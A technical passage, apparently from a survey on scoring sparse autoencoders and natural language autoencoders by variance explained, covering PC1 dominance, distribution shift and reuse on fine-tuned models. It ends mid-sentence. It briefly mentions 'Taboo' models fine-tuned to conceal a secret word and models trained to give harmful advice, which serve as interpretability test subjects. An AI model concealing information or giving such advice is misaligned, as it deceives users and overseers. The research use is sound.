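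The paper seems to have no published reply or replication yet. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, provides some independent evidence from SAEs with eight active features, trained on the middle layers of Pythia models. FVE rose from 0.81 on the 70M model to 0.96 on the 410M model, even though the squared error per token nearly quadrupled, because the variance grew 18-fold. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.81. The study is small, with one seed per SAE, and its author warns that 10 million training tokens were probably too few for the larger SAEs.

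### Features that rebuild PC1

A high FVE also doesn't show how an SAE rebuilds PC1. Suppose one learned direction has a component along PC1 and a component along some other direction $u$, and a second has the same PC1 component but the opposite $u$ component. If the SAE adds them in equal amounts, the $u$ components cancel and only PC1 remains. Any other choice of $u$ would work as well, and TopK training doesn't favor one over another, so SAEs trained from different seeds end up with different sets of directions and the same FVE.

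This matters to researchers who look for an SAE's most important features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions got worse when they removed each one from the reconstruction. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 expected for 50 randomly chosen features. The top features were mostly ones that jointly reconstruct PC1. Removing one leaves the others' components perpendicular to PC1 uncancelled, which probably explains most of the harm to predictions.

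In GPT-2, a small penalty on the size of the weights, which favours directions that point straight along PC1, raised the share of top features with a match from 6% to 95%. The variance left unexplained outside PC1 fell only from 13.94% to 13.87%, so reporting FVE outside PC1 would not have revealed the low share of matches either.

### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan propose a fix they call bypass. They compute PC1 from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what is left. They then add the original component back, because the language model depends on it.

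On Qwen, bypass cut the unexplained variance outside PC1 by about a third, from 33.0% to 21.8%, while ordinary FVE rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%. In the other eight models, bypass cut the unexplained variance outside PC1 by much less, between 0.8 and 4.9%. Top features became far more reproducible in every model where they had been less reproducible than average, and 73 to 99.5% of them had a match in another run with bypass.

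Two thirds of Qwen's gain came from tokens with very long activations, which make up less than 2% of the total. On those tokens, the ordinary SAE had used about 63 of its 64 features on directions partly aligned with PC1, which left almost none for the rest of the activation.

Bypass uses one extra number per activation, the PC1 component. When Delisle and Tan reduced the SAE to 63 features to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of its gain and three other models kept between 68% and 80%.

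The paper also tests whitening, which rescales the principal directions to have more equal variance before training. On Qwen, whitening lowered the error outside PC1 by 39%, slightly more than bypass did under the same budget, but raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the ordinary SAE. The whitened SAE would therefore rank last of the three by standard FVE but first by FVE outside PC1.

Getting a more informative score doesn't require retraining. Projecting PC1 out of both the activations and the errors of an existing SAE gives its FVE on the remaining directions. A bypass SAE needs this score too, because it is given the PC1 component without having to reconstruct it, so its ordinary FVE is bound to be high.

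### Leaving out the first token

Dropping the first token of every passage from the evaluation is simpler, and in some models it is enough. It reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. In Pythia-1.4B the share only fell from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%.

The difference depends on which tokens carry massive values. Sun and colleagues found them only on the first token in GPT-2, but in several other models they also appeared on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA 2 7B's vocabulary produce massive values when they come first, and that full stops and newlines can acquire them in a similar way. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of dropping the first token depends on the set-up. When Delisle and Tan left out the special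 marker that normally opens a text, dropping the first token lowered PC1's share only from 98% to 91%.

Filtering by activation length can catch these tokens wherever they occur. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* excludes tokens whose activations have a squared length more than 20 times the median. The long activations had made the score worse because the SAEs reconstructed them badly. Fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the error at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B.

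Delisle and Tan deliberately produced the same effect by training a GPT-2 SAE without very long activations. Its FVE was −2.53 on the full test text, but on ordinary tokens alone it explained 90.7% of the variance, compared with 90.6% for the standard SAE. Because PC1 holds most of the variance, a method that misses it on a small number of tokens can also have a very low FVE.

### Where the distortion is small

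Most of the published SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested showed much less distortion than the ones they trained themselves. For Gemma Scope 2, Google's SAEs for Gemma 3, the unexplained fraction of variance outside PC1 was typically about 2.1 times the reported unexplained fraction. One of these SAEs, for the middle of Gemma-3-1B, explained 88% of the variance overall and 73% outside PC1. The typical ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for the older Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and the GPT-2 SAEs of Gao and colleagues, though it reached 1.56 in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B.

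The figure for GPT-2 is low because Gao and colleagues rescale activations to length 1, so a token with a massive value counts about as much as any other. For the same SAE, the factor was 1.03 when Delisle and Tan scored the rescaled activations and 10.9 when they scored the original ones. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude the start marker, which probably helps them.

Passage length also matters, because each passage has only one first token. When Delisle and Tan scored a published SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of 2,049 tokens instead of 128, its FVE fell from 97.6% to 88.1%, although its FVE outside PC1 rose slightly, from 80.6% to 82.2%. They trained and tested their own SAEs on short passages, so the factors in the table above are probably larger than they would be on long documents.

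In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held only 11% of the variance, so the factor there could not be much above 1.1. The effect also occurs in DINOv2, a model that processes images in small patches, where PC1 held 96% of the variance. SAEs explained 98.7% of the variance overall but only 66% outside PC1. Adding an extra token to hold the extreme values reduced PC1's share to 4%. Overall FVE then fell from 98.7% to 59%, while FVE outside PC1 fell only from 66% to 57%.

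### Whether the rest matters more

Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance", a name that fits the properties they tested fairly well. They trained simple classifiers to recognise a text's topic, sentiment or emotion from its activations. Removing PC1 first changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model, while accuracy with PC1 alone was only 38 to 40%.

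The language model still depends on PC1. Replacing its component with a single average raised Qwen's prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44, so an SAE that failed to reconstruct it would be useless inside the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing it with the average for each position in the text left the loss unchanged at 2.60. The component must still be present, but it carries almost no information about a particular text beyond the token's position. An SAE can therefore get most of its FVE on Llama by reproducing something close to a constant.

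Not all of the variance outside PC1 helps the model predict text, either. When Delisle and Tan replaced the component along the second principal direction of Gemma-2-9B with its average, the loss fell from 2.76 to 2.67. An SAE that missed this direction completely would have a lower FVE outside PC1, but the model might predict text just as well with the SAE's reconstructions.

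## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders on unfamiliar data

The SAE that Delisle and Tan trained without very long activations scored far below 0 on text that included them. A change of domain can also push the score far below 0. Researchers often take an SAE trained on web pages and run it on medical questions or financial filings, or on a fine-tuned version of the model. The guarantee that a well-trained method should score at least 0 does not apply in these cases. How far the score falls depends on the reconstructions, how much the new activations vary, and which mean the baseline returns.

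### How a good score turns negative

Let $x$ be an activation from the new domain, $e = x - \hat{x}$ the method's error on it, and $\bar{e}$ the average error over the domain. The mean squared error then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{e}\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert e - \bar{e}\rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert \bar{e}\rVert^2$ measures the error shared by every activation. This shared error appears when the new domain has a different mean and the method reproduces only part of the difference. The other term measures how much the errors scatter around the shared error, and it grows when the activations vary in ways that the method reconstructs poorly.

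In the background example, FVE fell from 0.90 to −0.90. An offset of 3 in the second coordinate accounted for 36 of the total squared error of 38. The remaining 2 was scatter, the same as the whole error before the shift, so the method distinguished the activations from one another as well as before.

The baseline's error splits in a similar way. Let $V$ be the variance of the new domain, $\mu$ its mean and $\mu_{\text{train}}$ the mean of the training activations. A baseline that returns $\mu$ has an error of $V$. One that returns $\mu_{\text{train}}$ also pays for the distance between the means:

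$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu_{\text{train}}\rVert^2 = V + \lVert \mu - \mu_{\text{train}}\rVert^2$$

Suppose the training activations have a variance of 100 and the method has an error of 25 on them, for an FVE of 0.75. In a new domain the variance is 30, the method's error is 40, and the squared distance between the means is 50. The same reconstructions then have three different scores, depending on the denominator:

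| Denominator | Value | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the new domain's mean | 30 | 1 − 40/30 = −0.33 |
| Error of the training mean | 30 + 50 = 80 | 1 − 40/80 = 0.50 |
| Variance of the training data | 100 | 1 − 40/100 = 0.60 |

The offset part of the error is easy to repair, because adding one constant vector to every reconstruction removes it. If 22 of the 40 came from the offset and 18 from scatter, this correction would raise the standard score from −0.33 to 0.40. If all 40 came from scatter, it would not change the score.

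FVE can also turn negative when the reconstructions are no worse than before. Suppose the new domain consists of standard-form contracts, which are so alike that the variance falls to 20, and the method's error stays at 25. FVE is then 1 − 25/20 = −0.25. In a very varied domain, FVE can rise even though the error grows. If the variance rises to 250 and the error doubles to 50, FVE rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

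### Choosing between the baselines

The new domain's mean is the right baseline for testing whether a method can tell apart activations from that domain. It is a demanding baseline because the mean can't be known before collecting activations from the domain.

The training mean is a suitable baseline for testing whether the method beats a constant fixed before the new data arrived. However, a method can score well against it just by reproducing the change in the mean between domains. A method that returned the new domain's mean for every activation would have an error of 30 and a score of 1 − 30/80 = 0.625, which is higher than the 0.50 scored by the method in the example. A positive score against the training mean is therefore weak evidence that a reconstruction contains anything specific to its activation.

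Dividing by the training variance gives the method's error in fixed units. The fall from 0.75 to 0.60 means the error rose from 25 to 40. In the contracts example the score stays at 0.75, as it should if we only want to know whether reconstruction got worse. But this score ignores how little the contracts vary. Returning the average contract every time would score 1 − 20/100 = 0.80, which is better than the method's 0.75.

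Readers can work out all three scores if a paper reports the method's error, the variance of each domain and the distance between the means. Many papers report less. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, uses The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, for training and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for evaluation. Its formula for explained variance subtracts "the mean activation", but the paper does not specify which collection that mean is computed on. The choice probably matters little when both are general English text, but it could reverse the sign of the score on data less similar to the training text.

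### An SAE after its model was fine-tuned

The distribution of activations can also shift when the model changes, even if the inputs stay the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. They trained an SAE with 2,048 directions, 16 of them active at a time, on the original model's image vectors. They then fine-tuned the model to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image dataset, and ran the same SAE on the fine-tuned model's image vectors.

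The table converts their FVU to FVE. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same images and is 1 if the arrangements match up to rotation and uniform scaling. Feature overlap is the share of an image's active SAE features that are the same under both models.

| Model | FVE of the original SAE | CKA with the original model | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
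| Ordinary fine-tuning | −0.28 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the vectors | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty based on the SAE | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the SAE's score from good to below the mean baseline. The model improved at the task, with ImageNet accuracy rising from 68.3% to 81.3%, so the negative score reflects a mismatch between the SAE and the model rather than a fault in the model. The low CKA rules out a simple rotation or stretch as the whole explanation. But CKA ignores the means of the vectors, and Morelli and colleagues don't separate a shift in the mean from a change in the scatter around it, so part of the fall could come from a shift that adding one vector would remove.

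They describe an FVU above 1 as worse than a "zero-vector baseline", but their formula uses the mean baseline, which is harder to beat. At an FVU of 1.28, the SAE would still beat the zero vector if the squared length of the mean activation exceeded 28% of the variance.

The penalised models show that FVE can stay nearly level while the active features change. With the penalty on changes to the vectors, FVE fell by only 0.01, but the overlap of 0.67 means that roughly 3 of the 16 active features differed for a typical image. The SAE-based penalty discourages changes that the SAE's directions cannot express, so the resulting FVE of 0.75 is partly a product of the training objective.

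Published scores below zero seem to be rare for SAEs and transcoders. Besides this −0.28, one other example is the −2.53 that Delisle and Tan produced on purpose by leaving out long activations. It's hard to tell from published scores how often negative ones would occur in practice, since papers on unfamiliar data often report something other than standard FVE.

### General and medical SAEs

An SAE trained on a broad mix of text has a limited number of directions to cover many subjects. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that it uses most of them for common, generic patterns, and that an SAE trained on a single domain would describe that domain better. They trained SAEs on medical text, using layer 20 activations from two Gemma 2 models, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size.

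On medical text, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than the general SAEs at every level of sparsity. They also had higher cosine similarity and higher loss recovered, which is the share of the damage caused by removing an activation that is undone by substituting the reconstruction. The best rescaling factor was close to 1 for all the SAEs, so the general SAEs' reconstructions were not simply the wrong length.

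The paper's formula uses the variance of the errors, which leaves out any constant offset. The reported advantage must therefore come from differences in how much the errors vary, and the gap could be larger under standard FVE, which counts the offset.

It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from medicine. The SAEs trained on 49 million of the training set's roughly 50 million tokens, and O'Neill and colleagues describe no held-out split for the reconstruction scores. The medical SAEs may well have scored higher because they were tested on their own training text. About 94% of the examples come from one collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and every example has the same layout of question, options and answer. Directions in an SAE trained on this material can represent the layout as well as the medicine. Clinical notes or journal articles would be a better test of whether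 the SAEs had learned the domain.

O'Neill and colleagues don't report how well the medical SAEs do on general text. If specialisation frees up directions by dropping other subjects, we would expect those SAEs to do worse there, perhaps much worse.

They also fitted a linear map to predict each SAE's error vector from the activation. On medical text, the errors of the general Gemma Scope SAEs were more predictable than those of the medical SAEs, which suggests that the Gemma Scope SAEs had left out structure that a dictionary of directions could have captured. The medical SAEs left more variance unexplained after the linear prediction was added, but this number can't be used to rank SAEs. An SAE that always returned zero would leave none unexplained, because its error would be the activation itself, which a linear map predicts perfectly.

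### When the activations use other directions

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric explanation for why SAEs and transcoders do worse on unfamiliar data. Activations concentrate along a few directions, and so does a dictionary learned from them. When the kind of text changes, the activations' main directions rotate, but the dictionary stays fixed.

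To measure this, take the matrix $M = \mathbb{E}[x x^{\top}]$, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions that hold the most squared length. Let $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ be the projection onto the top $r$ of these in the new domain, $\Pi_{\text{train}}$ the same for the training data, and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ the projection onto the $r$ strongest directions of the dictionary. Lim and colleagues call the distance between the dictionary and the new domain the faithfulness gap:

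$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}}\rVert_F$$

The subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries. The gap is 0 when the two sets of directions span the same space and $\sqrt{2r}$ when every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other.

They prove a limit on how far the main directions can turn:

$$\lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{train}}\rVert_F \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{train}}}\lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{train}}\rVert_F$$

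Here $\gamma_{\text{train}}$ is the gap between the $r$-th and the next eigenvalue of the training matrix. A small change in $M$ can turn the directions only slightly unless this gap is very small, in which case the $r$-th direction and the next can easily swap places.

They also bound what a misaligned dictionary costs. Let $L(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \Pi x\rVert^2$ be the squared length lost by projecting activations with $\Pi$, and let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $M_{\text{new}}$. Then

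$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\text{dict}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

Any gap adds some reconstruction error, and the added error grows at most with the square of the gap. In two dimensions with $r = 1$, the upper and lower bounds on this added error are equal. For example, if the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the best single direction has an error of 1. A dictionary direction 30 degrees away has $\Delta^2 = 0.5$, which adds 4 × 0.5 = 2, for a total error of 3.

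In a real model the two bounds can be very far apart. PC1 held about 97% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2, so $\lambda_1$ is far larger than the difference between two neighbouring eigenvalues further down the spectrum. The same gap could therefore reduce the variance explained by a little or a lot, depending on which directions the dictionary misses.

The projection loss $L$ differs from FVE. It uses squared length around zero, so a shift in the mean counts as well as a change in variance, and it is not divided by a baseline. It also measures a projection onto $r$ directions instead of the method's reconstruction. The dictionaries that Lim and colleagues trained for GPT-2 have 24,576 directions, which almost certainly span the whole 768-dimensional space. The method may have the directions it needs but combine them badly or give them the wrong weights.

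### Tests on three kinds of shift

Lim and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs for GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B on general text. They tested the trained dictionaries on web text from after each model's training cutoff (a temporal shift), financial filings (a domain shift), and prompts from HaluEval, a benchmark designed to induce false answers (an adversarial shift). The table converts their gaps at $r = 64$ into overlap, the share of the new domain's 64 main directions that the dictionary's 64 strongest directions cover.

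| Method and model | Training data | Recent web text | Financial filings | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, GPT-2 | 73% | 70% | 25% | 22% |
| Transcoder, Pythia-1.4B | 53% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| SAE, GPT-2 | 26% | 26% | 6% | 6% |
| SAE, Pythia-1.4B | 23% | 19% | 4% | 5% |

The transcoder results fit the explanation well. Newer web text hardly changes the overlap in GPT-2, while filings and HaluEval reduce it to about a third of its original value. The SAE results fit less well, because the SAEs' strongest directions covered only about a quarter of the main directions even in the training data. Two random sets of 64 directions would overlap by about 8% in GPT-2 and 3% in Pythia, so the SAEs' overlap on filings is no better than chance, but it also started much lower than the transcoders' overlap.

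A larger gap didn't reliably mean more damage to the model's predictions. When the GPT-2 transcoder's output replaced the true output, the prediction loss changed by 0.028 on recent web text and by 0.020 on filings, where the overlap was far lower. Both SAEs also did less damage on filings than on recent web text. The main results don't include the loss change on the training data, so we can't tell how much of the damage comes from the shift.

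Lim and colleagues propose a repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, that needs about 2,000 prompts from the new domain. It rotates the dictionary onto the main directions of the new data, using the rotation that changes the dictionary least. In most settings it then refits the dictionary's directions by regularised least squares, using the feature weights already assigned to each activation. The refit also removes the offset on the sample by resetting the constant vector so that the errors there average zero. The part that decides which features are active stays the same.

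The table shows the absolute change in prediction loss before and after the repair.

| Method and model | Recent web text | Financial filings | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, GPT-2 | 0.0281 → 0.0167 | 0.0201 → 0.0009 | 0.0473 → 0.0014 |
| Transcoder, Pythia-1.4B | 0.0278 → 0.0269 | 0.0300 → 0.0230 | 0.0354 → 0.0276 |
| SAE, GPT-2 | 0.0185 → 0.0011 | 0.0089 → 0.0037 | 0.0406 → 0.0017 |
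| SAE, Pythia-1.4B | 0.0216 → 0.0207 | 0.0170 → 0.0098 | 0.0252 → 0.0163 |

The repair took under three seconds and did at least as well as five alternatives in 11 of the 12 cases. One alternative was retraining from scratch on 100 million tokens from the new domain. This may have been a weak baseline, because on HaluEval the retrained GPT-2 transcoder changed the loss by 0.276, nearly six times as much as the original did. The repair's gains were large on GPT-2 and modest on Pythia. On a public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the change in loss only from 0.065 to 0.060.

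Closing the gap isn't enough. Lim and colleagues also measured how much the model's output depends on the 32 most important features by removing them from the reconstruction. For the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, rotation alone brought the gap to 0, but this measure fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The refit without the rotation raised it to 0.85, and the two together raised it to 0.96. The problem therefore seems to be partly the geometry and partly that the feature weights no longer suit the rotated dictionary. Lim and colleagues report no FVE for the language models, so we don't know whether any of these methods had fallen below the mean baseline before the repair.

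### Held-out tokens, documents and domains

The data held back from training determines whether an evaluation can detect any of these failures. Splitting at random by token is the weakest option, because tokens from the same document can end up in both the training and test sets. Their activations share a topic, an author and often much of the preceding text. This split can reveal that a method has memorised individual activations, but not that it depends on particular documents.

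Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, of which 40 is between documents and 60 is between tokens of the same document. A method has learned the average of each training document perfectly and leaves 20 of the token variance unexplained. Its FVE on held-out tokens from the same documents is 0.80. On new documents the averages are unfamiliar, and if the method also leaves 30 of the 40 between documents unexplained, its FVE falls to 0.50.

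Holding out whole documents would expose this. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* does the equivalent for images by holding out whole images. Its SAE reached an explained variance of 0.9978 on the test images, which is good evidence that it hadn't merely memorised the training images. But the test images come from the same collection, so the score is little evidence of how the SAE would do on photographs from another source. Splitting by document can also fail when the data contains duplicates, such as the same news story on several websites.

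Measuring what happens under a shift requires a held-out domain, and the result applies only to that domain. The results on recent web text and financial filings differ too much for one to substitute for the other. If a researcher adjusts a method using some text from a domain, the rest of that domain no longer counts as unfamiliar. Lim and colleagues chose their repair's settings separately for each shift and tested them on 1,000 other prompts from the same source. Their results therefore apply to someone who already has a sample of the new data. Testing transfer would require another domain.

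Each domain should have its own score. If we pool equal numbers of activations from the training domain and the new domain in the first example, the average error is (25 + 40)/2 = 32.5. The pooled variance is the average of the two domains' variances, (100 + 30)/2 = 65, plus a quarter of the squared distance between their means, 12.5, which gives 77.5. The pooled FVE is therefore 0.58, which looks acceptable but hides the new domain's FVE of −0.33. *FineScope* uses the mean of each training batch, so its comparison depends on whether a batch mixes domains.

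For standard FVE, the mean should come from the domain under test and from enough documents to be reliable. Even a large number of tokens can give an unreliable mean if they come from only a few documents. With the variances above and only two long documents, the mean of the test tokens lies close to both, so the expected variance around it is 60 + 40/2 = 80 instead of 100. This makes the baseline's error too small, and a reconstruction error of 25 scores 0.69 instead of 0.75. With 100 documents, the expected variance would be 99.6. Estimating the mean on separate documents from the same domain avoids this bias, but with only a few of them the baseline's error would be too large. The training mean and training variance should both be computed on the training distribution and kept fixed for every domain.

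The test documents should also match the training documents in length and first-token handling, unless the aim is to study the effect of changing them. In Delisle and Tan's tests, longer passages alone lowered the FVE of a published SAE, so a drop in FVE between short questions and long reports could come from their length rather than their subject.

No fixed set of held-out domains covers everything a method will meet in use, but the features themselves may help identify unfamiliar inputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on several layers of image classifiers and compared each new image's active features with the average for its predicted class. On a vision transformer, a randomly chosen unfamiliar image looked less typical than a familiar one 98.6% of the time when the unfamiliar images were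 handwritten digits, and 72.6% of the time when they came from SSB-Hard, a more difficult set. They report no reconstruction scores, so it is unclear whether the SAEs also reconstructed the least typical images worst.

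## Natural language autoencoders applied to other layers and fine-tuned models

An NLA is trained to describe activations from one layer of one language model, and training it takes a lot of compute. Researchers have therefore tried existing NLAs on fine-tuned copies of the model, on other layers, and on text unlike most of the training data. FVE dropped little, if at all, in some of these tests and fell below zero in others, but the tests did not all use the same formula for FVE.

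### How an NLA learns to reconstruct

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both halves of an NLA from copies of the target model, the language model whose activations they want to read. The verbalizer is a complete copy, prompted to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a fixed factor, replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt, and the verbalizer writes a description a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. It reads the description and computes the reconstruction from its own vector at the last token.

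A fresh copy of the model outputs nonsense when given a middle-layer activation, because it has never received one as input. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages of ordinary text at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of each passage that a language model would most need to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. FVE after the warm start was typically between 0.3 and 0.4.

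The next stage trains both models on reconstruction itself. For an activation $h$ of the target model, the verbalizer samples a description $z$, which earns the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Text consists of separate tokens, so the error can't be passed back through the description by ordinary gradient descent. Reinforcement learning gets around this by making descriptions with high rewards more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns by ordinary regression on the descriptions it receives. A further penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from its starting behaviour.

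Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by roughly the same amount. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B for a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs raised its FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The final score is within the usual range of 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1, so a token with massive values can't dominate the total through its length. In their early experiments on Gemma-3-27B, a few very long activations had produced very large errors. They responded by taking a logarithm in the reward, and they kept the logarithm even after rescaling made it unnecessary for that purpose.

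The researchers also use FVE to compare progress across models, but a lower FVE on one model is weak evidence that its descriptions are less informative. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the ones for Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions revealed facts that the researchers knew the model had access to. The three NLAs also had different training budgets, and each FVE is measured against the variance of a different model's activations.

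### The text behind the published scores

About 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. For the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models, half the activations in the reinforcement learning stage came from chats.

The released NLAs come with short model cards that give an FVE. *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, published by kitft, gives 0.752 for Qwen2.5-7B, and *nla gemma3 27b L41 av* gives 0.763 for Gemma-3-27B. Both figures come from the training set, an equal mix of chatbot conversations from WildChat and web pages from Ultra-FineWeb, so neither is a held-out score.

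Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs transfer well to fine-tuned models, but they did not study this carefully. They usually train their Claude NLAs on an early version of a model, taken partway through post-training, and these NLAs also seem to work on the pretrained model and other variants.

### Fine-tuned copies of four models

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran each of the four released NLAs unchanged on fine-tuned copies of its target model (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B or Llama-3.3-70B). They compared the scores with those on the original model for the same prompts.

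Most of the fine-tuned models were "Taboo" models, which hint at a secret word but refuse to say it. There were 20 for each target model, each with its own word. The Qwen set also included three models trained to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and one trained to sound more human. All of these models were lightly fine-tuned on a narrow goal. The last addition, Qwen2.5-Coder, was trained much more heavily, on more than 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code. Its training also started from the base version of Qwen2.5 rather than the chat version that the NLA describes.

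Blasi Núñez and colleagues took activations a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the way through each prompt. Ten prompts were neutral sentences about trains, gardens and bakeries, and ten targeted what the fine-tuning had taught. For the Taboo models, the targeted prompts were demands to reveal the secret word.

They rescale both activations and reconstructions to a common length, which can be taken as 1 because it cancels out of the score. Write $h_{\text{ft}}$ for an activation of the fine-tuned model and $h_{\text{orig}}$ for the original model's activation at the same token of the same prompt. Their score is

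$$F = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h_{\text{ft}} - \hat{h}_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert h_{\text{orig}} - \bar{a}\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the original model's mean activation on neutral prompts. Each target model has a single $\bar{a}$ and $\sigma^2$, computed once and used for all of its fine-tuned copies. A change in $F$ therefore reflects only a change in reconstruction error, measured in units of $\sigma^2$.

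They also measure how far fine-tuning moved the activations, in the same units. They call this the activation shift:

$$s = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

A shift of 0 means fine-tuning left the activation unchanged, and a shift of 1 means it moved the activation about as far as neutral activations typically lie from their mean. The table gives the median shift and the average change in $F$ over the 20 Taboo models of each target model.

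| Target model | Shift, neutral prompts | Shift, Taboo prompts | Change in score, neutral prompts | Change in score, Taboo prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

The Qwen NLA scored 0.08 to 0.12 higher on each of the 20 Taboo models than on the original model. Its score did not change significantly on the models trained to give bad advice or to sound human. Its score on Qwen2.5-Coder fell so far that Blasi Núñez and colleagues consider the NLA unusable for that model.

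For the two Gemma models, the score rose on neutral prompts for nearly every Taboo model, and the small losses on Taboo prompts were not significant. Llama was the only target model whose lightly fine-tuned copies clearly did worse, with scores falling by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on Taboo prompts. Among the original models, scores increased with model size, so Llama started highest, and even its worst-affected copies scored about as well as the original Qwen.

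These results are encouraging for light fine-tuning, but the models tested had limited variety. All 80 Taboo models learned the same game with different words, so fine-tuning may have changed their activations in similar ways. The four models with other light fine-tuning all came from Qwen, the target model whose NLA performed best.

### How much of the shift the NLA follows

Suppose the verbalizer didn't notice the fine-tuning at all and wrote the same description as for the original activation. The reconstruction $\hat{h}$ would also be the same, and the squared error would be

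$$\lVert h_{\text{ft}} - \hat{h}\rVert^2 = \lVert h_{\text{orig}} - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lVert h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2 + 2\,(h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{orig}})\cdot(h_{\text{orig}} - \hat{h})$$

If the movement is unrelated to the existing error, the last term averages to about zero. The score would then fall by the activation shift, and a plot of the change in score against the shift would have a slope of −1.

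Blasi Núñez and colleagues fitted this slope over individual activations. It was −0.28 for Llama, −0.10 and −0.08 for the smaller and larger Gemma models, and +0.03 for Qwen. By this rough standard, even the Llama NLA tracked most of the shift. Its score dropped more both because the shifts were larger and because it lost more per unit of shift. On some single activations, the score fell by as much as 0.8.

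The last term may also explain why some scores rose. It is negative when fine-tuning moves activations towards the reconstructions the NLA already produced. The error then shrinks, and the score can rise even though the description hasn't changed. An NLA's reconstructions probably leave out much of what is specific to each activation, so any fine-tuning that makes activations more alike could have this effect.

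Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring the activation shift before reusing an NLA on a new fine-tuned model. This takes little compute, since it only requires running the two models on the same prompts. But it would be hard to set one threshold for all models. Gemma-3-27B had a median shift of 0.516 on Taboo prompts, yet its score fell by only 0.045, and for individual Qwen activations the shift was almost unrelated to the change in score (correlation 0.05).

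### What a score of zero means here

The denominator of $F$ is always the original model's variance on neutral prompts, so a score of 0 no longer means that the NLA does as well as predicting the mean of the activations being tested.

Suppose the fine-tuned model's activations on some set of prompts have variance $V$ around their own mean. Returning that mean every time would score $1 - V/\sigma^2$, which is 0 only if $V$ happens to equal $\sigma^2$. The standard FVE of the same reconstructions is

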